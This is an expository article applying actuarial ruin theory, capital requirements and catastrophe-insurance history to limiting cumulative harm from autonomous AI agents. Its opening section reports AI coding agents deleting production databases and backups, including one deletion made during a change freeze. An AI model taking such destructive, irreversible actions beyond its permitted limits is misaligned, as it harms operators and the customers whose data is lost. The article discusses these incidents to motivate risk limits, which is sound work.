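# Ruin probability as a risk constraint for autonomous AI agents

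## Ruin theory and its terms, applied to an AI agent

Ruin theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics that computes the ruin probability, the chance that an insurer's losses ever exhaust its capital. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began it in his 1903 doctoral thesis, and Harald Cramér and other mathematicians developed it between the 1930s and the 1950s. An insurer can use the ruin probability to decide how much money to hold or which risks to turn down. In principle, the operator of an autonomous AI agent could use it in the same way, by deciding how much harm is bearable and letting the agent act only as long as the chance of exceeding that amount stays small.

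An online shop might use an agent to read complaints, issue refunds and edit its order database. AI systems have already made mistakes in both customer service and database work. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs rental businesses. The deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records. The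 shop's owner cannot expect the agent to avoid every mistake, but can ask how much cumulative harm the business can bear and how likely the agent is to exceed that limit.

### The surplus process

An insurer starts with capital $u$. Premiums come in at a steady rate $c$ per unit of time. Each loss event is a claim, and $S(t)$ is the sum of all claims up to time $t$. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011), in *Notes on risk theory*, leave interest aside and write the surplus as

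$$U(t) = u + ct - S(t).$$

Ruin happens at the first moment when $U(t)$ is below zero. The ruin probability over a horizon $T$ is

$$\psi(u,T) = P\big(U(t) < 0 \text{ for some } t \le T\big),$$

and $\psi(u)$, without the $T$, is the chance that ruin ever happens.

The loading $\theta$ is the fraction by which income exceeds expected losses. *Sensitivity Analysis of Ruin of an Insurance Company in Ghana* (2024), for instance, sets the premium for each period at $(1+\theta)$ times the expected loss, with $\theta$ above zero. If $\theta$ were zero, the insurer would eventually go bankrupt with probability 1, however much capital it started with, because losses would at some point exceed their average by enough to use up that capital. How fast $\psi(u)$ falls as $u$ grows depends on the pattern of the claims.

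Suppose the shop's owner sets aside \$50,000 and credits the agent with \$1,200 a week for the work it saves. Wrong refunds cost \$400 a week. About once in a hundred weeks, a bad database edit costs \$60,000, which averages \$600 a week. Expected losses are therefore \$1,000 a week, and the loading is 0.2. After ten weeks without an accident, the surplus is \$58,000. An accident then would reduce it to minus \$2,000 and ruin the shop. Three weeks later, the same accident would leave \$400. A single accident can therefore ruin the shop during the first twelve and a half weeks. The chance of an accident in that time is about 12%, so $\psi(u)$ is at least that high. With another \$10,000 of capital, only accidents in close succession could ruin the shop.

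Ruin depends on the whole path of the surplus. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo point out that a calculation of only the total loss on a fixed date misses any deficit that arises earlier. They also note that the surplus crosses zero by a jump, at the moment of a claim, so ruin generally leaves a deficit. The ruin probability does not depend on the size of this deficit, so a deficit of \$2,000 counts the same as one of \$2 million.

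Two other risk measures do account for the size of losses. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that has only a small stated probability, such as 5%, of being exceeded. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average loss over a stated fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

### An agent in the insurer's place

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that takes instructions in ordinary language, forms plans, and acts on the world with little or no human oversight. Machine-learning researchers describe an agent's work as a loop in which the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action, and the surroundings change. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. This is unrelated to an insurance policy, which is more safely called a "contract". An episode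 is one run from start to finish. A reward is a number that scores each step, and training favours policies that collect more of it. A cost is a separate number that measures harm or the use of some scarce resource.

The insurer's equation applies almost unchanged to an agent in one test environment. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan in cash and aims to finish with the highest possible net assets, defined as cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost. It acts by calling software tools that order stock, change prices or send staff to a machine. Its income comes from sales. Rent for the machines is 80 yuan a day, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Selling an expired product brings a fine of 1,000 yuan per unit, so the fines for selling 40 expired units would equal the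 agent's starting cash.

An insurer's premium is set by contract, but the vending agent's $c$ depends on its sales. Demand is random, its parameters are hidden from the agent, and sales also depend on the agent's prices and stock. Four of the five models that Shi and colleagues evaluated did worse than a simple rule-based program. The loading therefore depends partly on the agent's policy, and nobody knows it in advance.

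The shop's agent is further from an insurer than that:

| Term | Insurer | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital $u$ | Money in hand at the start | Total harm the owner has agreed to bear |
| Income $c$ | Premiums | Sales, wages saved, a top-up of the budget, or nothing |
| Claim | A payment due under a contract | One harmful event, valued in money |
| Loading $\theta$ | Margin of premiums over expected claims | Margin of income, if any, over expected harm |
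| Horizon $T$ | The planning period | An episode, or the time until someone reviews the agent |
| Ruin | Insolvency | Cumulative harm beyond what capital and income cover |

Ruin theory can be applied to a new subject as long as something in that subject corresponds to each of the theory's terms. *Subsidising Inclusive Insurance to Reduce Poverty* (2021), for example, applies it to households that may fall below a poverty line. Above the line, the model of a household's growing capital is the same as that of an insurer that earns interest but collects no premiums.

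### Where the mapping strains

Premium income is the weakest part of the analogy. An insurer collects premiums to pay claims, but the shop's owner keeps the money the agent saves in wages or brings in through sales. If the owner counts that money as $c$, a very productive agent is allowed to do more harm, possibly to customers who receive none of it. If the owner counts none of it, the equation becomes $U(t) = u - S(t)$. The surplus can then only fall, and because claims keep arriving, ruin is certain in the long run, so a limit on $\psi$ makes sense only over a finite horizon. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designs a runtime that works roughly this way. The agent begins with a fixed budget, which risky actions use up and nothing refills.

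Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a real premium instead. For each job, an insurer would charge the expected loss plus a loading and an amount proportional to the CVaR. This restores the missing income, but the insurer receives that income, so the surplus process is again the insurer's, not the shop's.

Someone also has to choose the starting capital $u$. *Alarm System for Insurance Companies* (2010) leaves the choice to the company. The shop's owner has the same freedom but may not know how much of a loss the shop would have to bear. Xu and colleagues observe that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage. Insurance may or may not cover it. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning older contracts whose wording never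 addressed such losses. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability contracts and that most clients have not checked theirs. Cyber insurers are also revising their contracts, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If an owner counts on \$500,000 of cover and then discovers an exclusion, $u$ was much smaller than assumed, and any ruin probability calculated from the larger figure was too low.

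$S(t)$ is a sum, so all the losses in it must be measured in the same unit. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on all changes, and Fortune (2025) reported that the data concerned more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The loss presumably differed for each of them. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a single write to a database may be harmless for an analyst, costly for a software firm and catastrophic in financial operations. They therefore value each job by customer, task and the record of what the agent did. On simulated customers this cut the average pricing error from \$17,700 to \$569, and experts who audited 300 of the valuations accepted 295. The result is encouraging, but the losses came from documented rules and a simulator, since no claim histories for AI agents exist yet. The method also values only *claimable*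 loss, after a deductible and up to a limit, so the sum leaves out harm above the limit and harm for which the contract provides no claim.

An owner who thinks some harms should not be added together can keep separate accounts, each with its own capital. Chen's design allows this because it can set boundaries by legal entity, period, type of action, and currency or asset class. The drawback is a higher chance that at least one account fails, which may be close to 10% for ten accounts that each have a ruin probability of 1%.

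Irreversible harm is harder to cover with capital, which protects people by compensating them. That works well for a wrong refund but badly for a deleted archive with no backup. When a harm does have a price, irreversibility mainly makes it more expensive. In Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the capital needed varied 22-fold across the test environments, and was higher where the heaviest actions were more irreversible. Some harms, such as deaths, can't be made good with any amount of money, so it is sensible to count the event itself as ruin. The owner's capital, $u$, then has no effect on the ruin probability. If such an event arrives at a constant rate $q$ per day, the ruin probability over $T$ days is $1 - e^{-qT}$, and only changing what the agent is able to do would lower it. At a rate of one in 10,000 per day, it is 1.8% over 180 days and 31% over ten years.

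The size of a loss alone can have a similar effect. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that much larger losses are almost uninsurable. They add that no institution can insure against extinction.

### Whose ruin

"Ruin" can refer to the agent's budget, to the operator, or to third parties, and these can come apart.

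In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier simulation with a single machine, a run fails when the agent cannot pay a daily fee of \$2 for ten days in a row. This ruins the agent's budget but harms nobody outside the simulation. A real operator may even welcome such an outcome, since a \$500 allowance is meant to stop the agent from spending more than that. The operator is ruined when losses exceed what the firm itself can pay. This can happen while the agent's budget is untouched, for example if the budget covers refunds and the loss comes from the database. Third parties can be ruined while the operator stays solvent. For example, a rental business may close if a supplier's agent loses the business's reservations.

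The law largely decides who pays for the harm an agent causes. *The Agent Economy* (2026) lists three possible payers: the agent's creator or operator, a compulsory liability insurer, or the agent itself, out of cryptocurrency it has posted as a stake. It recommends beginning with the operator and moving gradually to the other two. Under each arrangement the payer's capital is finite, and whoever suffered the harm bears the deficit at ruin. In economics, a decision maker has limited liability when it does not bear losses beyond its remaining capital. An agent with a small stake therefore loses little at its own ruin, and its victims bear most of a large loss.

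### What a ruin limit has to answer

A rule such as "keep $\psi(u,T)$ below 1%" means little unless its author specifies which harms enter $S(t)$ and whose capital $u$ is. The choice of horizon $T$ matters too. *Alarm System for Insurance Companies* remarks that perhaps any system will eventually be ruined if nobody intervenes, and a limit that resets every day permits much more risk over a year. An agent that refuses every refund and never touches the database has a ruin probability of zero but is no use to a shop, so agents should also be judged by how much work they can do at a given level of risk.

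A common cause is a single hidden condition that makes many losses more likely at once. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week, with \$40 at stake in each. If it errs independently in 1% of cases, it loses about \$400 a week and hardly ever more than \$900. If instead it misreads the refund rule in one week out of a hundred and gets every case wrong that week, the average loss is still \$400 a week, but the bad week costs \$40,000. Two bad weeks in a row, before anyone notices, would exhaust the owner's \$50,000. An owner who had seen only the average would not know which agent the shop had. A common cause can also affect many firms at once. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to a figure Trout and colleagues cite, so one defect could reach thousands of shops in the same week.

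## An insurer with independent claims: the Cramér–Lundberg model

The classical model of an insurer, named after Cramér and Lundberg, rests on three assumptions. Claims arrive as a Poisson process, which means that they come at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$, and the time since the last claim does not help predict when the next one will come. The claim sizes, $X_1, X_2, \dots$, are independent of each other and of the arrival times, and all follow the same distribution, with mean $\mu$. Income arrives at a constant rate $c$. Expected losses are $\lambda\mu$ per unit of time, so with a loading of $\theta$, $c = (1+\theta)\lambda\mu$. If $\theta$ is positive, the surplus rises on average, and ruin occurs only if total claims at some point exceed the starting capital plus the income received by then.

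### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg found an upper limit on the ruin probability that depends only on the capital and one other number. The derivation below follows the survey *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*, which traces the method to the actuary Hans Gerber.

Take some positive number $r$ and convert the surplus into a score, $e^{-rU(t)}$. The score is close to zero when the surplus is large, and it is above 1 exactly when the surplus is negative. Income lowers the score and claims raise it. Over a time $t$, the two effects together multiply its expected value by

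$$\exp\big\{\big(\lambda(E[e^{rX}]-1) - cr\big)\,t\big\}.$$

For one positive value of $r$ the two effects cancel. Actuaries call this value the adjustment coefficient, $R$, and it solves

$$\lambda\big(E[e^{RX}]-1\big) = cR .$$

Both sides of this equation are zero at $R=0$. Just above zero the right side is the larger one, because income exceeds expected losses. The left side curves upwards, though, and eventually catches up, as long as the claims are light-tailed. That means, roughly, that very large claims are so rare that $E[e^{rX}]$ stays finite at least for small $r$. (Strictly, it must also grow without limit as $r$ approaches the end of the range where it is finite.)

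With $r=R$, the expected future score always equals the present score. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no rule for quitting before a deadline changes the average outcome. So suppose that the game stops at ruin or at time $T$, whichever comes first. The average score at that moment must equal the score at the start, $e^{-Ru}$. Every path that ends in ruin has a score above 1, and the other paths have scores above zero. The chance of ruin by time $T$ therefore cannot exceed $e^{-Ru}$. This is true for every $T$, which gives Lundberg's inequality:

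$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru}.$$

The inequality is not exact because the score of a ruined path is $e^{RD}$, where $D$ is the deficit at ruin, and this is usually well above 1. On paths that survive forever, the surplus grows without limit and the score tends to zero. The exact ruin probability is therefore $e^{-Ru}$ divided by the average of $e^{RD}$ over the ruined paths.

### Exponential claims

Suppose that one claim arrives per unit of time on average, that claims have mean 1, and that the loading is 0.25, so $c=1.25$. Suppose also that claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a claim above $x$ is $e^{-x}$. Then $E[e^{rX}] = 1/(1-r)$, and the equation for the adjustment coefficient becomes

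$$\frac{R}{1-R} = 1.25R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = 0.2 .$$

*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives the general formula for exponential claims with mean $m$ as $R=(c-\lambda m)/(mc)$, which leads to the same value.

The exponential distribution also makes the deficit easy to handle, because it has no memory. If a claim is larger than the remaining surplus, the excess is again exponential with mean 1, however much surplus there was. The average of $e^{0.2D}$ is then $1/(1-0.2)=1.25$, and

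$$\psi(u) = 0.8\,e^{-0.2u}.$$

To keep the ruin probability at 0.5%, the insurer needs capital of $u = 5\ln 160 \approx 25.4$, or about 25 average claims. Lundberg's inequality alone gives 26.5, which is only slightly higher. Adding only 11.5 units of capital makes ruin ten times less likely. The capital required for the same 0.5% limit depends heavily on the loading, falling from about 110 at a loading of 0.05 to about 15 at 0.5.

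The online shop from earlier is in a much worse position. Its losses on wrong refunds are steady enough to subtract from income, which leaves the rare \$60,000 database error as the only claim. With the owner's \$50,000 of capital, the chance of eventual ruin is 53%. Lundberg's inequality gives a capital requirement of roughly \$580,000 to keep that chance within 0.5%. If a working backup cut the cost of each error from \$60,000 to \$6,000, the requirement would fall by a factor of about seventy, to about \$8,000.

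### Claims with a heavy tail

If the claims instead follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a claim above $x$ is $(1+x)^{-2}$, the mean is still 1, so the expected losses, income and loading are unchanged. However, large claims are more common. About one claim in a hundred exceeds 4.6 under the exponential distribution and 9 under the Pareto. A claim above 20 is practically impossible under the exponential distribution, but about one Pareto claim in 441 is that large.

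Lundberg's inequality is no help here. $E[e^{rX}]$ is infinite for every positive $r$, so there is no adjustment coefficient. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (2013) notes that the coefficient exists only for light tails and switches to a limit formula for heavy ones. The formula, known as Veraverbeke's theorem, holds when capital is large:

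$$\psi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\theta\mu}\int_u^\infty P(X>x)\,dx .$$

Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, gives a short proof built on the principle of "one big jump". With heavy-tailed claims, a large fall in the surplus almost always comes from a single enormous claim, while everything else goes about as expected. In the example, the surplus after a time $t$ is near $u+0.25t$, and a single claim causes ruin if it is larger than that. Adding up this chance over all times gives

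$$\psi(u) \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{dt}{(1+u+0.25t)^2} = \frac{4}{1+u}.$$

A 0.5% limit on ruin probability now requires capital of about 800, more than thirty times the figure for exponential claims. This is slightly too low because the formula is exact only as capital tends to infinity; a more precise calculation gives about 845. To make ruin ten times less likely, the insurer needs ten times the capital, whereas with exponential claims it needs only another 11.5 units.

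An operator might not be able to determine which distribution applies even from a hundred recorded incidents, because the two differ most in claims too rare to appear in such a short record.

The basic pattern still holds when claims lead to further claims. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) models liability for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In this model, one claim can lead to later "by-claims", much as a corrupted database might lead to months of complaints. If the chance of a main claim above $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$ and the by-claims have a lighter tail, the ruin probability falls like $u^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With no by-claims and the numbers above, the formula reduces to $4/u$.

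If a partner pays half of every claim, the remaining halves still have a heavy tail, which shrinks at the same slow rate. Capping each claim works far better. Suppose an agent's permissions prevent any one action from costing more than 9 units, a cap that affects only one Pareto claim in a hundred. An adjustment coefficient then exists (about 0.17), and Lundberg's inequality gives a capital requirement of about 31 instead of 800. If the large losses still happen, but an insurer pays everything above 9 units and charges one and a half times its expected cost, the operator needs about 47. For an agent that can occasionally do enormous damage, limiting the damage from any one action is therefore much more effective than increasing the budget.

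### From a formula to a rule for actions

A ruin limit becomes a constraint on decisions when an operator chooses, out of all the sets of activities it could permit, the one with the highest expected gain for which $\psi(u)\le\varepsilon$. Calculating $\psi$ again for every possible combination would be tedious. Lundberg's inequality offers a shortcut, because the limit certainly holds if $e^{-Ru}\le\varepsilon$. The operator can set

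$$k = \frac{|\ln \varepsilon|}{u}$$

and check whether $R$ is at least $k$. That is the same as checking whether

$$c \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{k}\big(E[e^{kX}]-1\big).$$

The right side acts as a price for the claims, in income per unit of time. Buhlmann, in *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, derives insurance premiums this way. He starts with the ruin probability a company will accept, calculates $k$ from that and the company's capital, and then prices each risk. The prices of independent risks add up, so the company can assess each risk separately and still control the total risk. Gerber, in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, shows that a company that prices every risk this way with the same $k$ keeps its adjustment coefficient at $k$ and its ruin probability below $e^{-ku}$.

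The same calculation can decide whether an agent may start doing something new. Suppose that an agent makes one mistake a week, with exponential costs that average \$1,000, and brings in \$1,250 a week. Its operator has set aside \$26,500 and wants a ruin probability of at most 0.5%. Then $k$ is 0.2 per \$1,000, and the price of the existing mistakes is \$1,250 a week, so there is no room to spare. The operator is considering three new kinds of action. Each would cause \$100 of expected harm a week and bring in \$300:

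| Loss per accident | Frequency | Expected harm per week | Income required per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | Once in 10 weeks | \$100 | \$111 |
| \$10,000 | Once in 100 weeks | \$100 | \$319 |
| \$20,000 | Once in 200 weeks | \$100 | \$1,340 |

An operator who cared only about expected gain would permit all three actions, since each adds \$200 a week. Under the ruin limit, the action with \$1,000 accidents is acceptable and leaves \$189 a week to spare. The action with \$10,000 accidents falls \$19 short alone, but the operator can permit it together with the \$1,000 one. The operator cannot permit the action with \$20,000 accidents, although its expected harm is no higher. An action with Pareto losses would have an infinite price, and Gerber calls such a risk uninsurable.

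The price of an action also depends on how much money the operator has. If the operator had \$53,000, $k$ would be half as large, and the action with \$20,000 accidents would need only \$319 a week. Bühlmann criticises actuaries who work "bottom up", pricing each risk by itself without checking whether the total keeps the company stable. The same criticism would apply to a fixed list of safe and unsafe actions for AI agents, drawn up without considering how much loss each operator can bear.

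The rule has two weaknesses. The first is that it relies on an upper bound, so it can reject actions that would satisfy the limit. In the extreme case of Pareto losses, the price is infinite, so the rule always rejects them, even though enough capital brings their ruin probability below 0.5%. The second weakness is more dangerous. Adding prices is valid only if losses are independent, so the rule would be too permissive if losses had a common cause.

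### A government's disaster budget

Yokomatsu and Pflug's *Optimal risk reduction and insurance for government infrastructure protection* (2026) applies a constraint of this kind to public spending. The government in their model maximizes its expected budget while keeping the probability that its debt ever passes a fixed ceiling at or below 8%. To reduce its losses, it can build defences, such as levees, that prevent damage up to a level $s$, and buy insurance that pays the part of the remaining damage above a level $a$.

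The example is hypothetical but uses data from Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation exposed to cyclones, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. Disasters strike 0.57 times a year on average and cause damage averaging 5.75% of GDP. The government starts 2.66% of GDP away from its debt ceiling. Without defences or insurance, the ruin probability is about 75%, according to the formula for exponential claims. The best plan that satisfies the constraint has defences up to 6% of GDP and insurance for any further damage above 3% of GDP.

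The government would build some defences even without a ruin constraint, because they pay for themselves. Insurance costs 1.5 times its expected payout, so buying it lowers the expected budget. Yokomatsu and Pflug prove that the government buys insurance only when it could not otherwise meet the ruin constraint. The premium is therefore part of the cost of the constraint, and a government with less capital has to buy more cover.

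One of their numerical results is doubtful. They report that when the government starts 5.32% of GDP from its ceiling, moving the insurance threshold from 3.5% to 4% of GDP raises the ruin probability from 2.4% to 28%. They take this as a sign that the ruin probability can rise very steeply near the best plan. But Lundberg's inequality contradicts the 28% figure. With their parameters and defences still near 6% of GDP, the adjustment coefficient at the higher threshold is about 0.66, so the ruin probability cannot exceed $e^{-0.66\times 5.32}$, or about 3%. The jump probably comes from the coarse grid in their numerical method. The argument about why the government buys insurance does not depend on this result, but the exact position of the best plan might.

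### De Finetti's objection

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti objected that real companies do not behave as the model assumes. For the probability of ruin to stay small forever, the surplus has to keep growing, and the owners can never take the profits. *Optimal periodic dividend strategies for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2020) notes that because companies do eventually pay out profits, the calculated probability is not their actual probability of ruin.

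In the exponential example, an insurer with capital of 25.4 has a ruin probability of 0.5% only if it keeps all its income, which adds about 250 units to its surplus over 1,000 units of time. If the owners instead withdraw everything above 25.4 as soon as it comes in, ruin is certain. It takes about 3,900 units of time on average, but there is roughly a one-in-five chance that it happens within the first 1,000. A shop owner who sets aside a budget for an agent's mistakes and spends everything the agent earns is in the same position.

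De Finetti proposed instead to maximise the expected present value of the dividends (payments to owners) up to ruin. In many versions of this problem, the best plan is to pay out everything above a fixed barrier, and *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008) extends this result to more models. The new goal makes the model more realistic but gives up the limit on ruin. In *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013), ruin occurs with probability 1 under the best plan. Maximising dividends may suit shareholders, who can lose only what they left in the company, but it is a poor goal for an agent whose losses fall on customers. Some later work combines payouts with a restriction. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) limits how early ruin may come, and *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint*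 (2022) fixes a target for the surplus at the end of the period and looks for the payments that make ruin least likely.

A finite horizon is the simpler answer. The owner leaves the income alone until a fixed date and limits only the chance of ruin before then. European insurance regulation, for example, uses a horizon of one year. Delsing, Mandjes and colleagues (2018), in *An optimization approach to adaptive multi-dimensional capital management*, state an exact formula for exponential claims. In the example, it gives these capital requirements for a ruin probability of 0.5%:

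| Horizon (average number of claims) | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 17 |
| 100 | About 24 |
| Unlimited | 25.4 |

The horizon makes surprisingly little difference beyond the first hundred claims. An insurer that survives the early period has usually built up enough surplus to be safe, so most ruins happen early. With Pareto claims, by contrast, an enormous claim can come at any time. The single-jump estimate for a horizon of 100 is about 130, compared with 800 for an unlimited horizon. (The true figure is somewhat higher than 130, because the estimate ignores the ordinary ups and downs of the surplus.)

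When the horizon ends, the owner can withdraw the gains and start again with the original capital, but a 0.5% limit per period allows a ruin probability of nearly 5% over ten periods. Delsing and colleagues recommend recalculating the capital at regular intervals as new claims come in, which at least lets the insurer respond if losses are worse than expected.

Buhlmann argues that an insurer that uses past profits to support new business is paying a hidden dividend, because the original ruin probability assumed that those profits would stay in place to protect the existing business. In his example, an insurer's business suddenly doubles, and the capital it needs rises from 81.71 to 115.56. He thinks the owners should put in the full difference of 33.85, even though past profits have raised the surplus to 105.30, only 10.26 short of the new requirement. He notes that de Finetti made this criticism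 in 1957. An operator could easily make the same mistake with an agent that has worked for months without an accident, by treating its accumulated surplus as a reason to give it new powers. The agent would then have less protection against its old risks than the operator had planned.

### The size of the deficit

The ruin probability also doesn't measure the size of the deficit at ruin. In the exponential example, the average deficit is 1, the same as the average claim. With Pareto claims and capital of 800, about half of all ruins leave a deficit above 800, and the average deficit is infinite. Both insurers can satisfy the same 0.5% limit, but their customers face very different losses if ruin occurs.

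Hans Gerber and Elias Shiu developed a more general measure in the 1990s. Let $\tau$ be the time of ruin, $U(\tau-)$ the surplus just before it, and $D$ the deficit. The Gerber–Shiu function is

$$m(u) = E\big[e^{-\delta\tau}\,w\big(U(\tau-),\,D\big)\,\mathbf{1}_{\{\tau<\infty\}}\big].$$

The factor $e^{-\delta\tau}$ gives less weight to later ruin, and the last factor is 1 if ruin happens and 0 if it does not. The user chooses the penalty function $w$. When $\delta=0$, the result is the ordinary ruin probability if $w=1$, and the expected deficit, counting outcomes without ruin as zero, if $w=D$.

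An operator can limit the expected deficit $m(u)$ instead of the ruin probability $\psi(u)$. In the exponential example with capital of 25.4, the expected deficit is 0.005. For the Pareto claims it is infinite at any level of capital, so no budget could satisfy the limit, and the operator would have to restrict what the agent can do. If no single action could cause a loss of more than 9 units, the deficit at ruin could not exceed 9, and with a ruin probability of 0.5% the expected deficit would be at most 0.045.

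## Losses that arrive together: Hurricane Andrew, the London reinsurance spiral and Solvency II

The Cramér–Lundberg model lets an insurer add up the prices of its risks because it treats all claims as independent. Claims from houses on the same coast are not independent, since one storm can damage thousands of houses. The insurer can still use the model if it counts each storm as one claim, but it then needs far more capital. In the earlier example with exponential claims, capital of 25.4 average claims kept the ruin probability at 0.5%. If the same losses came from storms, each a thousand times as costly as one of those claims and a thousand times as rare, income and expected losses would be unchanged. The model would also be the same, with money measured in thousands of claims and time in thousands of periods. For the same ruin probability, the insurer would therefore need capital of 25.4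 average storms, or 25,400 of the original average claims.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida near Homestead on August 24, 1992, and caused about \$15.5 billion of insured losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). At least 11 insurers became insolvent, according to official sources, while the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures over 1992 and 1993. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the catastrophe-modelling company AIR Worldwide, add that the storm seriously depleted the capital of about 30 others.

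According to PropertyCasualty360 (2012), the industry had based its worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which cost about \$4 billion when it hit South Carolina in 1989. Clark (1992) pointed out in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew and Hugo had nearly identical maximum winds by the measurements then available. But the Miami area had nearly four times the population of Charleston, the main city in Hugo's path.

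Insurers had once tracked such concentrations. From the 1930s they used pins on a map to mark the houses they covered against windstorms, so that no single storm would hit too many of them. Churney and Ma explain that most companies had dropped this slow work by the 1960s and 1970s, when large catastrophes were rare, and that many estimated future losses from their own short claims records. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, looked at the total value insured in each state. A broker quoted in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) remembers that figures for a single county would have seemed "crazy granular".

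Premium income did not reveal the danger either. According to another 2012 article in PropertyCasualty360, one executive had thought his agents were doing an excellent job until the company paid out more than it had made in the previous 20 years. In ruin theory terms, he had greatly overestimated the loading because he estimated it from a period that happened to contain no very large claim.

### Simulating storms instead of extrapolating losses

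Karen Clark, AIR's founder, had proposed a better method six years before Andrew. Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, argues that past losses are a poor guide because catastrophes are rare, and populations, building codes and repair costs change between them. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake cost \$364 million, or \$4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. By some estimates, a repeat in 1985 could have caused more than \$30 billion of damage.

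Clark's model therefore simulates the storms. For each simulated year, it draws a number of hurricanes and, for each one, a point on the coast, a central pressure, the radius of the strongest winds, a forward speed and a direction. From these it calculates the wind speed in every affected zip code, converts that speed into a percentage of damage, and applies the percentage to the value an insurer covers there today. After thousands of simulated years, the insurer can see how often its total loss exceeds any given amount.

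The method needs a long record of storms but only a current list of houses. Clark had 86 years of weather data, which included 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States. The method also doesn't need an estimate of how losses at neighbouring houses are correlated, because each simulated storm hits all the houses in its path.

Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed \$13 billion, while the industry's own early estimates were around \$5 billion. AIR's success persuaded many insurers to buy models, although one storm provides little evidence about whether a model's probabilities are right. Even the cost of a known storm remains uncertain. Insurance Journal reports that modelling companies' estimates for a repeat of Andrew on the same track today range from \$70 billion to \$100 billion.

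Insurers also changed what they were willing to cover. GAO's *Catastrophe Risk* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes insurers using models to limit their loss in a given scenario, commonly to 10–20% of their capital. Florida set up a reinsurance fund, tightened its building codes and let insurers replace the usual \$500 deductible for wind damage with one of 2–5% of the sum insured. In 2004, four hurricanes caused more than \$20 billion of insured losses in Florida, but only one insurer failed, which industry participants and state officials credited to the reforms. But the costliest of the four caused a loss of about \$8 billion, roughly half of Andrew's, so 2004 did not show that the industry could survive another Andrew.

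### The London spiral

In London in the 1980s, reinsurance contracts made losses arrive together. Under an excess-of-loss contract, a reinsurer pays the part of a loss above a fixed amount, called the retention, up to a limit. Reinsurers bought the same kind of cover for themselves, mostly from other reinsurers in London, so a large loss could return to a company that had already paid it once.

Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* quotes an example with two insurers. A and B each have a retention of \$1 million, and each sells the other \$9 million of cover above it. A then suffers a direct loss of \$3 million.

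| Payment | Total paid by A | Total paid by B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays the original loss | \$3m | \$0 |
| B pays A the \$2m above A's retention | \$3m | \$2m |
| A pays B the \$1m above B's retention | \$4m | \$2m |
| B pays A \$1m, since A has already used its retention | \$4m | \$3m |
| The same \$1m makes six more round trips | \$10m | \$9m |
| A pays B \$1m and has no cover left | \$11m | \$9m |

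A has paid \$11 million and recovered \$9 million, so its net loss is \$2 million. B has paid \$9 million and recovered \$8 million, so its net loss is \$1 million. An original loss of \$3 million has produced \$20 million in gross claims.

The result is worse for larger losses. If the original loss were \$10 million, A would claim its full \$9 million from B, and B would claim \$8 million of that back from A. A would lose \$9 million and B again \$1 million. A's \$9 million of cover would therefore reduce its loss by only \$1 million, the amount of B's retention.

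On July 6, 1988, an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) cites an official inquiry that found 43,000 claims on 11,500 reinsurance contracts. Gross claims reached an estimated \$15 billion, on an original loss of \$1.4 billion. *Oil on troubled waters* (Symons and Tosh, 2004) gives almost the same figures.

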